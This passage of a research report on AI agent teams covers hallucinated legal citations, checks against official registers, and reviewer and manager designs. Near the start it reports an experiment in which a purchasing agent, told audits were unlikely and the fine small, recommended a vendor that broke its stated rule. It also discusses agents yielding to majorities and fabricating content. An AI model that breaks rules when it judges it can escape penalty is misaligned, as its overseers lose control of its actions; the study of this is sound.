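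The absence of sanctions is closer to a difference in kind. A court could punish the attorney in *Mata v. Avianca*, and other lawyers could take note. Reid and colleagues stress that an agent is not accountable for its actions, so responsibility stays with people. Yet agents do react to sanctions they read about. In an example from *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a purchasing agent's prompt required orders above 1,000 dollars to go to vendors with an environmental certificate, and the agent obeyed. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely to catch a violation and that the fine was 2,400 dollars, the agent weighed the fine against the savings and recommended the cheapest vendor without a certificate.

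The agent would never have paid that fine, but it acted as compliance theory predicts a company facing one would. So a theory built on sanctions can predict the behaviour of an agent that can't be sanctioned. This experiment, though, was about obeying a stated rule. The threat of a penalty may well not make an agent less likely to invent a rule, because an agent can't avoid an error it has no means of noticing.

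Human experts share errors too, as readers of the same personnel journals presumably did. But no company can employ exact copies of one person as its manager, compliance officer and critic, so human theorists had no reason to study this extreme case of correlated error. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) describes agents that differ only in their prompts as "the same reasoner asked to wear different hats". In its simulations of policy debates, giving each perspective a different model significantly reduced artificial consensus.

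Going along with a group without being convinced is not new, since Janis's advisers did it. A historian can ask people years later what they really thought, but it is doubtful whether agents had a belief to ask about, and the traces that Ni and Zou found in models that had given in do not settle the question. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, handle this by using words such as "plan" only for behaviour that would count as planning in a person, without implying a similar mechanism. "Yielding" and "dissent" need the same care. This may be a difference in kind, but it matters less in practice than in philosophy, because a manager needs to know whether an approval depended on evidence, and can test that by changing the evidence.

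Teams of AI agents differ from human organisations in speed and volume only by degree, but many human safeguards need time to work. In 2016, 74 papers cited the Van der Geer phantom. Zhao and colleagues estimate nearly 147,000 hallucinated citations for 2025. The HSE's panel could correct a false rule because someone was annoyed by it, wrote in and waited for a reply. A team of agents can invent a rule, plan around it and file the result before anyone outside the team has read a message, so a correction can change the result only if it happens during the run.

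## Checking citations and rules against official registers

A program can check citations against a register while a team of agents is still working, early enough to stop the manager from acting on a false one. A register is an official or reference database of laws, court decisions or publications. The program also needs a way to report an inconclusive result, since a source may be missing because an agent made it up or because the register is incomplete.

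### The procedure, step by step

1. Extract the citation, the claim it supports, and the country and date that matter.
2. Normalise the citation, so that different ways of writing it lead to the same entry.
3. Look up the entry in the register (the existence check).
4. Select the version in force on the relevant date (the in-force check).
5. Compare that text with the claim (the support check).

The program returns "confirmed" if the source exists, was in force on the date and supports the claim. It returns "contradicted" if a complete register has no such entry, if the provision was not in force, or if the text conflicts with the claim. In every other case it returns "cannot be decided".

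In the fitness app example, the program would extract "Article 57" and "Personal Data Protection Law" from the compliance agent's message. It would also extract the planned launch date and the claim that a foreign operator may store health data abroad after filing a notice. It would then normalise the law's name, which agents may write in English, in Arabic or as "PDPL", to a single identifier such as Saudi Royal Decree M/19. If the program mistook the law for the GDPR, which has 99 articles, it would find an Article 57 and could miss the error. The Saudi law ends at Article 43, so the program returns "contradicted" and can skip the last two steps.

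This result shows that the citation is false, but the permission could still exist under another article number. If the manager tells the compliance agent only that Article 57 doesn't exist, the agent may try one that does, such as Article 29, which Alrajeh gives as the article on sending data abroad. The lookup would then succeed, and the program would have to compare the article as amended with the claim. It would find no thirty-day notice there. But Saudi law leaves some deadlines to implementing regulations, so the program would also have to search those before it could report that the notice rule itself was invented.

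The check should run as soon as the compliance agent posts its message, because later summaries may drop the citation.

Some compliance agents approve texts without retrieving the relevant provision. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes an agent that scores texts from 0 to 1 for compliance with thirteen Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international legal instruments. At start-up, the agent retrieves the three passages closest to the question "what are the key points of this document?" and has a model summarise them. The model then scores every text against that one summary. If a text scores above 0.80, it passes without the agent retrieving a passage on its subject.

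In a test, the agent correctly sorted all fifteen texts into conforming and non-conforming. It would still have no reliable way to detect a false article number, because the summary may not mention the relevant law. Its underlying model, GPT-OSS-120B, rarely gave the right article of the Saudi law in Alrajeh's benchmark.

### What public registers offer to software

CourtListener, the free archive of US court opinions, has a lookup service for checking citations. Free Law Project (2024), the non-profit that runs the archive, launched the service in April 2024 as a guardrail for legal text written with AI. It covered nearly ten million citations at launch and now covers 18,119,492, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*.

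A program can send the service up to 64,000 characters of text, or about 50 pages. The service finds the case citations, corrects their form (for example from "576 US 644" to "576 U.S. 644") and returns a code for each. The right-hand column gives a cautious reading of each code.

| Code | Meaning | What a checker can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The citation matches a decision | The reference exists, but the case name still needs checking |
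| 300 | The citation matches several decisions, as "1 H. 150" does | Cannot be decided without the name or the court |
| 400 | The series of reports is unknown, as in "33 Umbrella 422" | Probably false |
| 404 | The form is valid, but CourtListener has no match | Cannot be decided |
| 429 | The request exceeded a limit | Not checked yet |

The service returns code 200 when it finds a case at the cited volume, series and page, even if the citation gives the wrong case name. The hallucinated "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" would get a 200 because another case starts on that page. The service also returns the name of the case it found, and the program has to compare that name with the one in the citation.

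A checker that ignores code 429 (too many requests) can also leave citations in long documents unchecked. The service looks up at most 250 citations per request and 60 valid ones per minute. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had over 1,000 citations, which would take about 17 minutes to look up, and such a checker would miss most of them.

CourtListener's lookup doesn't cover statutes or regulations. A checker can look up US federal regulations in the eCFR, an online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Developer Resources* describes an interface that returns three dates for each title (a main division of the Code): the latest amendment, the latest issue, and the date through which the text is current. A checker needs the last date because the text won't yet include newer rules. Users can search the full text as it stood in eCFR on a chosen date, and the timelines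 described in eCFR's *Reader Aids* show how a section has changed. Software can also retrieve past corrections to the Code, according to Microsoft's page on a third-party connector, *eCFR (Independent Publisher) (Preview)*.

US agencies publish new and proposed rules in the Federal Register, a daily journal. According to the Federal Register's *REST API & Interactive Documentation*, the API's data come from the files for the print edition and can contain errors, such as misspelled agency names. A search by agency could therefore miss a real rule.

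Akarajaradwong and colleagues note that the UK, Australia and Canada publish statutes as they stood on a given date. The British texts are on legislation.gov.uk. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives every act a fixed identifier (32016R0679 for the GDPR), which makes citations easier to normalise. It also publishes consolidated texts that merge an act with its amendments, but these have no legal force.

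None of these registers would help with the fitness app. Alrajeh compiled an Arabic and English index of the Saudi law's articles and their subjects, and knew of no published equivalent. A company could make such a list in a day, since it needs only 43 entries.

### The same answers against two databases

Gaps in a register can make good citations look false. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, put 100 questions about Ukrainian law to each of four commercial models. A program extracted the articles cited in the 400 answers and looked them up in a database built from Ukrainian court decisions, which contains an article only if a court decision in the collection cites it. The score, called citation grounding, is the share of an answer's citations that the database contains. For an answer *r*, with *C*(*r*) as the set of its citations and *G* as the database,

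CG(*r*, *G*) = |{*c* ∈ *C*(*r*) : *c* ∈ *G*}| / |*C*(*r*)|.

An answer that cites five articles, four of which are in the database, scores 0.8.

Ovcharov scored the same answers against two versions of the database. The sparse version, from May 2026, held about 467,000 records of a court citing a provision. Ovcharov derived the dense version from the same national registry of decisions ten weeks later, and it held 331 million. The table gives the average score per answer, excluding answers without citations.

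| Model | Citations | Sparse database | Dense database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 483 | 0.855 | 0.997 |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 424 | 0.823 | 0.998 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 386 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 361 | 0.791 | 0.989 |

Between 15% and 21% of the citations appear to be hallucinated when checked against the sparse database, but only 0.1% to 1.1% do when checked against the dense one. Of all 1,654 citations, 386 were missing from the sparse database and four from the dense one.

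The dense database also held more kinds of source, so Ovcharov simulated random samples of its records to test whether size alone could explain the change. If a sample keeps each record with probability *p*, an article that courts have cited *k* times appears in the sample with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For a sample the size of the sparse database, *p* is about 0.0014, so an article with 1,000 citations has a 76% chance of appearing and one with 100 citations has a 13% chance. Samples of this size reproduced the sparse database's scores to within 0.018 on average, so those scores mostly measured how often courts cite an article.

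To find out which database was more accurate, Ovcharov checked a separate collection of statute texts. It contained all 54 of the citations that the sparse database had rejected from a fifth system, a model that searches court decisions before answering, so every rejection was a false alarm. In an earlier version of the paper, Ovcharov had taken this as a sign that the check was cautious, but withdraws that interpretation in the new version because rejections that are always wrong provide no evidence about fabrication.

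Two of the four citations missing from the dense database are fabrications. They cite Article 393 of the Housing Code and Article 1522 of the Civil Code, but those codes end at Articles 193 and 1308 respectively. A third, Article 210 of the Labour Code, is real, but no court decision in the database cites it. The fourth, Article 261 of the Labour Code, falls within the code's range but appears in no edition that Ovcharov could search. It may be a repealed article whose text the collection lacks, but Ovcharov could not confirm this.

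The low rates in the dense column leave out some errors. The program recognised only citations to sixteen codes and the constitution, so it would have missed a law that a model had made up entirely, which was the most common invention in the Thai benchmark. The dense database also contains some article numbers that don't exist, because another program extracted them from court decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 led against the sparse database and Nova Pro against the dense one, but no two models differed significantly at any database size, so the results don't show which model is best.

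A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size and date of the database used. Nobody can repeat the sparse half of this experiment because a routine update overwrote that version of the database.

### Why most alarms can be false

When few citations are false, even a small gap in a register can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose 10 of 1,000 citations are false and a lookup catches 95% of them, or 9.5 on average. If the register lacks 5% of real sources, the lookup also flags 49.5 of the 990 real citations, so 9.5 of 59 flags are correct, or about 16%. If the register lacks 0.1% of real sources, there is about one false alarm, and about 91% of flags are correct.

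In general, if a share *q* of citations is false, the lookup catches a share *h* of them, and the register lacks a share *m* of real sources, then the share of flags that are right is

*qh* / (*qh* + (1 − *q*)*m*).

The table applies this formula with *h* = 95%. The last two rows use error rates that Liu and colleagues found in drafts by GPT-5.1 and GPT-3.5.

| False citations | Flags that are right, register lacks 10% | Register lacks 5% | Register lacks 0.1% |
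|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 16% | 91% |
| 6.57% | 40% | 57% | 99% |
| 25% | 76% | 86% | 99.7% |

So a better model makes the checker's alarms less reliable, even if the checker hasn't changed. If most alarms are false, people may well start to ignore them all.

A 10% gap in a register's coverage is realistic for case law. CourtListener lacked 2,854 of the 27,949 distinct citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from federal appellate briefs. Most of the missing citations were in the formats of the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis. A program can recognise those formats and return "cannot be decided", which would prevent many false alarms.

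Successful lookups are much more reliable than failed ones. In the example with a 5% gap, about 941 citations pass, of which on average only 0.5 are false. A developer can safely use a lookup to confirm that a source exists, but should use it to reject a source only if the register is complete. A complete register is feasible for a single statute, because the official text lists every article. Akarajaradwong and colleagues followed a similar rule in their Thai benchmark by leaving out citations they couldn't check against their database, such as those to sections of repealed laws whose text it didn't contain.

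There is no complete register of scientific references. Badalova and Mayr tested five reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 of the references as real and found the other 33 to be false or otherwise faulty.

| Checker | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
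| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Fewer than half of RefChecker's flags were right, even though nearly a third of these references were faulty. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, if only 1% of references were faulty, about 2% of its flags would be right. Badalova and Mayr name several causes of the checkers' errors, including incomplete databases and misread references in PDF files. An agent that passes a reference as structured data, with the title and authors in separate fields, would avoid some of these errors.

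### How well agents check legal citations

A checking agent can look further when the register has no entry. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts to test how well this works. They took 1,000 passages from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 excerpts were text generated by older models about what a court had decided, and the researchers checked them against Westlaw. Of the 4,499 citations, 1,107 contained one of the five kinds of error described earlier.

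The researchers scored the agents on a test set of 390 excerpts. Most agents could take up to 30 steps per excerpt, such as looking up a citation or searching an opinion or the web. Recall is the share of errors an agent found, and precision is the share of its flags that were right. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

With tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors (its recall), compared with 58.2% without them. Only 40.8% of its flags were right (its precision), which gave it an F1 score of 55.0%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Opus 4.8, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were right, which gave it a higher F1 score of 68.8%. Precision would be lower in ordinary use, where far fewer than a quarter of citations contain an error.

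| Type of error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Found by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent source | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Name and reference that do not match | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Source that does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

The perfect scores in the first row probably overstate how well agents would do on citations that models fabricate in practice. The non-existent citations in the test used series of law reports that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". A model drafting a brief is more likely to invent a page in a real series, which is harder to spot.

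Five of the six agents did worst on page references. Liu and colleagues say the main reason is that the page numbers of many decisions are available only in commercial databases. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers.

The test set also contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener lacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 in other ways, for example by finding another opinion that cited the same case, and left 33 undecided.

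The agents also wasted much of their effort. GPT-5 repeated a citation lookup in 39.7% of excerpts and reached the limit of 30 steps in 29.5%. An ordinary program would not repeat lookups or forget a citation, so it makes sense to have one do the routine lookups and give an agent only the cases the register can't settle. The agents did find more than ten mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs, such as "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*.

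### Real sources that do not support the claim

An existence check can't catch a real article cited for the wrong subject. If the compliance agent cites Article 13 of the Saudi law for its notice rule, the lookup succeeds, even though that article covers what a company must tell people about their data.

Alrajeh proposes looking up every cited article number before anyone sees the answer, and expects this to turn nearly all fabrications into warnings with little overhead. This seems too optimistic for a plain lookup. The benchmark's scoring program could catch wrong numbers because it had the right answers, which a company's checker doesn't have. But a checker can print the article's official subject next to the number. A manager who reads "Article 13 (information duties)" beside a claim about storing data abroad has a fair chance of noticing the mismatch.

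Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether models can do this comparison themselves. Verma took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs, altered some of them, and had fourteen model configurations judge whether the cited text supported the claim. When a citation included a page number, the model got the text of that page, so missing page numbers could not be the problem. The table shows how four of the configurations did on court opinions.

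| Model | Caught: unrelated case | Caught: another case from the same opinion | Caught: wrong page of the right case | Valid citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

The fourteen models caught 93% to 100% of unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. When they missed a wrong page, it was usually because the page was about the same topic as the claim. Telling them to check that the cited page supported the claim raised detection by 7 to 36 percentage points, but also led them to reject more valid citations.

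Some of the "wrong" pages may support the claim, since a court can discuss one point over several pages. Three legal analysts who judged a sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. Mislabeled pages could explain some of the misses, but are unlikely to explain 40% or more of them.

Better access to page numbers would therefore solve only part of the problem that Liu and colleagues found. The problem also matters for statutes, although Verma didn't test them, because neighbouring articles often deal with related subjects. In Alrajeh's benchmark, the wrong citations were often to articles close to the right one. If a claim about data transfers cites the wrong article, a support check will probably catch the error more reliably when that article is about fines than when it is a neighbouring article about a different kind of transfer.

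Support checks do have an advantage because unsupported citations are common, as Onweller and colleagues found for research agents. If 30% of citations are unsupported, a checker with GPT-5.4's rates for wrong pages would be right in about two-thirds of its flags, compared with about 4% if only 1% are unsupported.

### Law that has changed

A provision's current wording may support a claim that its wording on the relevant date did not. In a case from the Thai benchmark, an insured woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. In 2014, the Supreme Court decided that the relevant section did not name sisters as heirs. A new version in 2015 added siblings. A model reached the same decision as the court when given the old text, but awarded the sister the money when given the current text.

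Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law that the legislature has since amended or repealed. Among Supreme Court decisions, the share is 67.1%.

To measure the harm, researchers gave 13 open-weight models the right sections of law for 1,670 cases, once in the version in force on the date of the decision and once in the current version. Repealed law often had no current text. The table shows how many points the models lost with the current version, on the bar exam's scale of 0 to 10.

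| What happened to the cited law after the decision | Cases | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Only the wording changed | 331 | 0.00 |
| The rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repeal | 424 | 0.79 |

These losses look small partly because the models were weak, scoring at most 5.8 points even with the right text. The strongest models lost more, up to 1.35 points with repealed law. The share of answers that reached the court's verdict fell from 58.4% to 53.9% with repealed law, so it mainly made the reasoning worse.

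When the rule had changed, the models cited the right section but applied the wrong rule. The match between the sections they cited and those the court relied on fell by only 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1, so a check of section numbers would hardly have detected the error.

Nor can a program tell whether an amendment matters by measuring how much text it changed. The researchers compared versions by their three-character sequences. If *T*(*x*) is the set of these sequences in a text *x*, the distance between versions *a* and *b* is

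*d*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − |*T*(*a*) ∩ *T*(*b*)| / |*T*(*a*) ∪ *T*(*b*)|,

which is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with nothing in common. Changes of wording alone cost next to nothing at any distance, while changes of the rule cost 0.21 points even when the distance was below the median. An amendment to the Thai Bankruptcy Act replaced "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115" and thereby removed the protection of some buyers. A checker should therefore report any difference between versions and leave it to a model or a person to judge whether the rule changed.

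It is best to have the search tool choose the version of the law. In a second experiment, the models searched for the law themselves, and a program restricted the results to the text in force on the date of the case, so the models never had to choose a date or a version. Scores were 0.11 points higher on amended law and 0.47 points higher on repealed law than when the models searched the current text. These gains were smaller than in the first experiment, partly because the tool often failed to find the right section, and models that hardly searched gained nothing.

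The Thai cases concern the rules in force on the date of a past decision, but a team planning a launch needs the rules that will be in force on the launch date. A team working in August 2023 on an October launch would have had to apply the Saudi law, which came into force only in September. The program should therefore extract the launch date in the first step, and the check has to run again if that date changes.

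### Claims that no register can settle

A register holds the text of a law, but whether the law applies depends on facts about the company. The fitness app's team would need to know whose data the app collects and where. The program can fetch the article that defines the law's scope, but it has to get those facts from someone who knows the business.

Checking a register also cannot settle how a rule should be interpreted. Suppose the law has a special rule for health data and the app records only a user's daily step count. If the text doesn't make clear whether a step count is health data, and no court or regulator has decided the point, there is nothing to look up and the result should be "cannot be decided".

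It is also hard to confirm that no rule exists. A single provision can refute the claim that nothing in Saudi law restricts storing data abroad, but confirming that claim would mean searching every law and regulation. If a program finds no such rule, it can report only that result and which sources it searched.

Public registers don't contain a company's internal policies either, but a company can build its own register with the number, text and start date of each policy. With such a register, Anysphere's support system could have checked its claim about "one device per subscription" before answering. But if staff don't keep the register complete, it will produce the same false alarms as Ovcharov's sparse database.

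Many rules combine parts that a program can check with parts that need judgment. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a rule that a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is material.

Rhodes had four models sort conditions from several sets of rules into those that a fixed procedure could check and those that need judgment. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates US brokers, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of these conditions as checkable, and Llama-3.1-70B classified 145.

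On the rules of a working AI agent, the models mostly erred by labelling conditions that needed judgment as checkable. GPT-4o did this for 71% of the 24 such conditions, though the exact figure is uncertain because the sample is small and the reference labels for real rules came from a language model. The error is worrying because a checker that treats a matter of judgment as a simple lookup will return "confirmed" when it should return "cannot be decided". Rhodes suspects that such rules look mechanical because they name data fields such as "customer_consent_logged".

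Rhodes's remedy is to use the models' agreement only to choose candidate conditions for automatic checking. The program written to check each condition must then pass tests, including one that it reads only data the agent cannot write. The same requirement makes sense for citations, because a log kept by the harness would show whether the compliance agent opened the law, while the agent's own statement would not.

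### Preventing false citations at the source

A developer can also have agents cite provisions by identifier instead of writing out the citations themselves. The search tool returns each provision with an identifier, and the harness accepts only identifiers that a search has returned during the same run. A program then fills in the name of the law, the article number and the text from the register. The compliance agent could not have cited Article 57 under this arrangement, because no search would have returned it. Such tools can already connect to CourtListener: Free Law Project's *Legal APIs and Data* describes a server that gives AI assistants direct access to CourtListener's data.

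The rule also covers agents that have a search tool but don't use it, like OpenThaiGPT in the Thai benchmark, because they have no identifiers to cite unless they search.

An agent can still choose a real provision that has nothing to do with its claim, so the support check is still needed. The search may also return a repealed article, or a law without the regulations that set its deadlines. Alrajeh warns that retrieval won't fix such errors unless the collection records which texts are still in force and the legal level of each. An agent can also state a rule without citing anything, so the harness should send back any message in which an agent claims a legal duty or permission without giving an identifier.

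## Designing teams whose objections carry information

A register can expose an invented article, but a team still depends on its reviewers to judge how a rule applies to a company or whether a plan is sensible. Developers can change which sources each agent sees, which agents may block a result, which models they run on, when they see one another's answers, and what an objection must contain. Most published systems change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

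### Who sees the sources

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a team in which one agent drafts a document from a set of sources and two others review it. The first reviewer, a checker, compares the draft with the sources. If even one claim lacks support, it labels the draft "fabricated" and the draft goes back for revision. Drafts that pass go to a critic, which scores their argument and clarity from 0 to 100 and usually sends back anything below 85. The critic never sees the sources, because the program gives it no tool for opening them. Waites reasons that a reviewer who knows the evidence may overlook a gap in the argument.

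Over 474 tasks, the checker labelled 381 of 733 drafts (52%) fabricated. One task could produce several drafts. The label also covers true statements that the sources don't document. The checker rejected six consecutive descriptions of the system's own features, and Waites defends these rejections even where the features existed, because the documentation did not show them.

Waites takes the nearly even split between the two labels as a sign that the checker could tell good drafts from bad ones, but a coin toss would produce the same split. Nobody compared the labels with an independent reading of the drafts, so the checker's rates of missed fabrications and false alarms are unknown. The study was also observational, with no control group such as a single agent doing all three jobs or a critic with access to the sources. Waites presents the results only as a reason to run such comparisons.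 Every agent ran on a Claude 4.5 model, and the system drafted the paper about itself under Waites's direction.

One case suggests how the design might encourage honesty. The drafting agent had to summarise the themes of a literature, but its only source was a search transcript with titles and snippets. It first made up themes, which the checker rejected. It then submitted a plain bibliography, which passed the checker but got 28 points from the critic. The agent then refused the task and listed four alternatives, and the critic gave this response 85 points. However, the agents had been reading about institutional design at the time. In a note in the university's repository, Waites adds that the system asked for a case study on honest refusal after receiving an earlier draft of the paper.

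Access to sources doesn't help if an agent never opens them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Anthropic's Claude Code could download the papers that a manuscript cited but never did. A system that had to read the cited papers found 46.7% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code. In machine learning, that system found 53.3% and Claude Code found 60.0%, a difference that could be chance. The models probably knew the machine learning literature well enough to spot errors from memory. The system that had to read the papers also combined models from three companies, which may explain part of its lead in astrophysics. Since models know little about the Saudi data protection law, a developer should probably require a compliance reviewer to open it.

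Debate among agents can't replace checking the facts. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), agents attacked one another's reports of software flaws, and this review caught errors of reasoning but not errors of fact. In three cases, all the agents agreed on a wrong finding. In another failure, a test program seemed to confirm a leak in an encryption library but had only detected its own calculation.

### Critics with a veto

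Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe a financial analysis system built by their company, Isotopes AI. A planner writes down what an acceptable result must look like, and the user approves the plan before work starts. Critics for code, charts and the final output can each veto a result, which sends it back for another attempt. The critics and the code-writing agents run on models from different companies.

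The company counted what happened in 522 sessions with customers.

| Outcome | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Critics accepted the first attempt | 130 |
| Work passed after the code critic sent it back | 337 |
| Work passed after the chart critic sent it back | 7 |
| Work passed after the output critic sent it back | 7 |
| The user rejected the result | 41 |

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report that the system intercepts over 90% of errors before users see them. This claim is based on the share of all sessions that users did not reject, which was 92.1%. That share includes 130 sessions in which the critics had nothing to intercept. Without them, it falls to 89.5% (351 of 392 sessions).

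The company counted an error as caught whenever a critic sent work back, whether or not the critic was right, and as missed only if the user rejected the result, so even 89.5% is not a detection rate. A critic that rejected every first attempt and accepted every second one would appear to have caught an error in every session that the user accepted. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure how often critics rejected good work. Many of the code critic's catches may also have been ordinary debugging, since they include syntax errors.

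The reported overhead of 38.6% is the share of spending in those 392 sessions that went on attempts after the first. Those later attempts added about 63% to the cost of the first attempts. This increase doesn't include what the critics cost when they reviewed the first attempts.

On one task, matching nine invoices with a list of expenses, the team was right in 18 of 20 trials and a single agent in 6 of 10. With so few trials, the difference could be chance (Fisher's exact test gives *p* = 0.14). The single agent seemed to do worse when asked to check its own work, abandoning a correct answer in three of five trials.

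### Whether anyone acts on an objection

A reviewer can send work back and still have little effect on it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of team on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems, with every agent running on the same model. One was a pipeline in which a planner divided the problem, a solver answered it and a reviewer either accepted the answer or returned it with advice. The other was a shared discussion in which three agents worked on one answer and all had to approve it.

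| | Pipeline with reviewer | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism followed by a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Average tokens per problem | 400,351 | 616,499 |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but the solver usually kept its answer. Requiring the solver to acknowledge the criticism lowered accuracy. Putting the advice directly into the solver's working text helped somewhat but didn't close the gap. Developers who want objections to matter should therefore check where the objection appears in the next agent's context, and shouldn't treat a polite reply as proof that the agent used it.

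The share of changed answers only approximates the consequence test, because Yang and colleagues did not rerun the solver without the criticism, and models often change an answer when asked to reconsider without being given a reason. The two teams also differed in several ways at once. A single agent with repeated attempts solved 78.8% of the problems using about an eighth of the pipeline's tokens, so it is the sensible choice for easy work.

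### A manager's power to demand revision

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, September 2026) describes an experiment at Leiden University in which teams of five agents wrote market reports on 43 gaming laptops, based on product pages and customer reviews. Two teams wrote about each laptop, with the same models in the same roles. The only difference was that one team's manager could order agents to revise their work, up to twice per report, while the other team's manager could only comment.

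| | Manager could only comment | Manager could demand revision |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Reports with all listed specifications right | 43 of 43 | 42 of 43 |
| Tokens per report | 49,370 | 74,781 |

The reports were also slightly clearer without the power to demand revision, by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, although this result depends on which of the five language-model judges are included. Two people who compared the reports for 20 laptops preferred the one from the team without the power in 21 of 39 choices, which is about what guessing would produce.

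The 53% increase in hedging is better evidence, because a program counted the words. Before any revision, the two teams' drafts contained equal amounts of hedging. When the manager ordered a revision, the writer typically kept 88% of its text and added words such as "may" and "could". Some of this caution may have been justified, which a word count can't measure. But in a compliance team, the same habit would turn "Article 57 allows foreign storage" into "the law may allow foreign storage", which is no truer and is harder to look up.

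Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work and harms it when the manager can only give an opinion. Their data support at most the claim about harm. The specifications were the only part of the reports that anyone could check, and nearly every report got them right, so managers had almost no errors to correct. The claim about improvement rests on a comparison with other studies, in which hierarchies did better on questions with short, checkable answers and worse on open-ended ones. Those studies also differ in many other ways. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the shared discussion beat the pipeline even though the answers were checkable, but the pipeline's reviewer had no answer key.

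The advice to revise work in response to a failed check, rather than a manager's general dissatisfaction, is plausible but unproven until someone tests it directly. One way would be to plant false specifications in the researcher's notes and give only some of the managers a tool for looking up specifications.

### Mixed models

Models from different companies share many errors, so mixing them is unlikely to solve the problem alone, and the experiments are mostly discouraging. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate in 80 mixed teams of small models did 1.04 percentage points worse than a simple majority vote of the same models. Teams of identical agents did worst of all, but among mixed teams, accuracy depended on how good the members were, not how different they were. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed teams only occasionally beat the best team built on a single model. Bertalanič and Fortuna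 also tested teams of ten split evenly between two models, and agents in these teams yielded about as often as agents in uniform teams.

These studies used small models and measured whether a team answered questions correctly, not how well it reviewed work. The evidence is slightly better for reviewers. When Mahmud combined the verdicts of three models from different companies, the majority verdict was right for 97.4% of the chip designs. The best single reviewer did equally well, so a developer who can afford that reviewer gains little from adding two more.

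If a team uses different models, it may help to hide which agent belongs to which group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), agents followed a wrong majority 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about its members. The rate was 16.7% when the majority belonged to the agent's own group and 7.6% when it belonged to another. When agents reasoned before answering, the 13.3% rate fell to 6.7% and group membership no longer had a significant effect.

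### Blind first answers

A developer can also record each agent's answer before it sees the others', when there is no majority to conform to. This preserves the split votes that warned of errors in Shu's experiment until debate removed them. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models the problem mathematically, with the success of a discussion depending on how accurate a single agent is and how often agents side with the majority in public while disagreeing in private.

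Having agents answer independently doesn't guarantee a better decision, however. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) contains 2,400 test cases, built from reports on accidents and emergencies, in which an agent must comply with, refuse or escalate a request from a superior or colleague. In one set-up, three specialist agents judged the request separately, then read one another's views if they disagreed, and a final agent decided. The researchers also tested three models without this exchange of views, so that the final agent saw only independent judgments. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 61.2% with Llama-3.1-8B, barely changed with Phi-4, and fell from 66.8% to 63.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

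A team can get the benefits of both blind answers and debate by saving the blind answers for the manager before the agents exchange evidence. One round may be enough, since nearly all the benefit of debate in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* came with the first exchange.

### What an objection must contain

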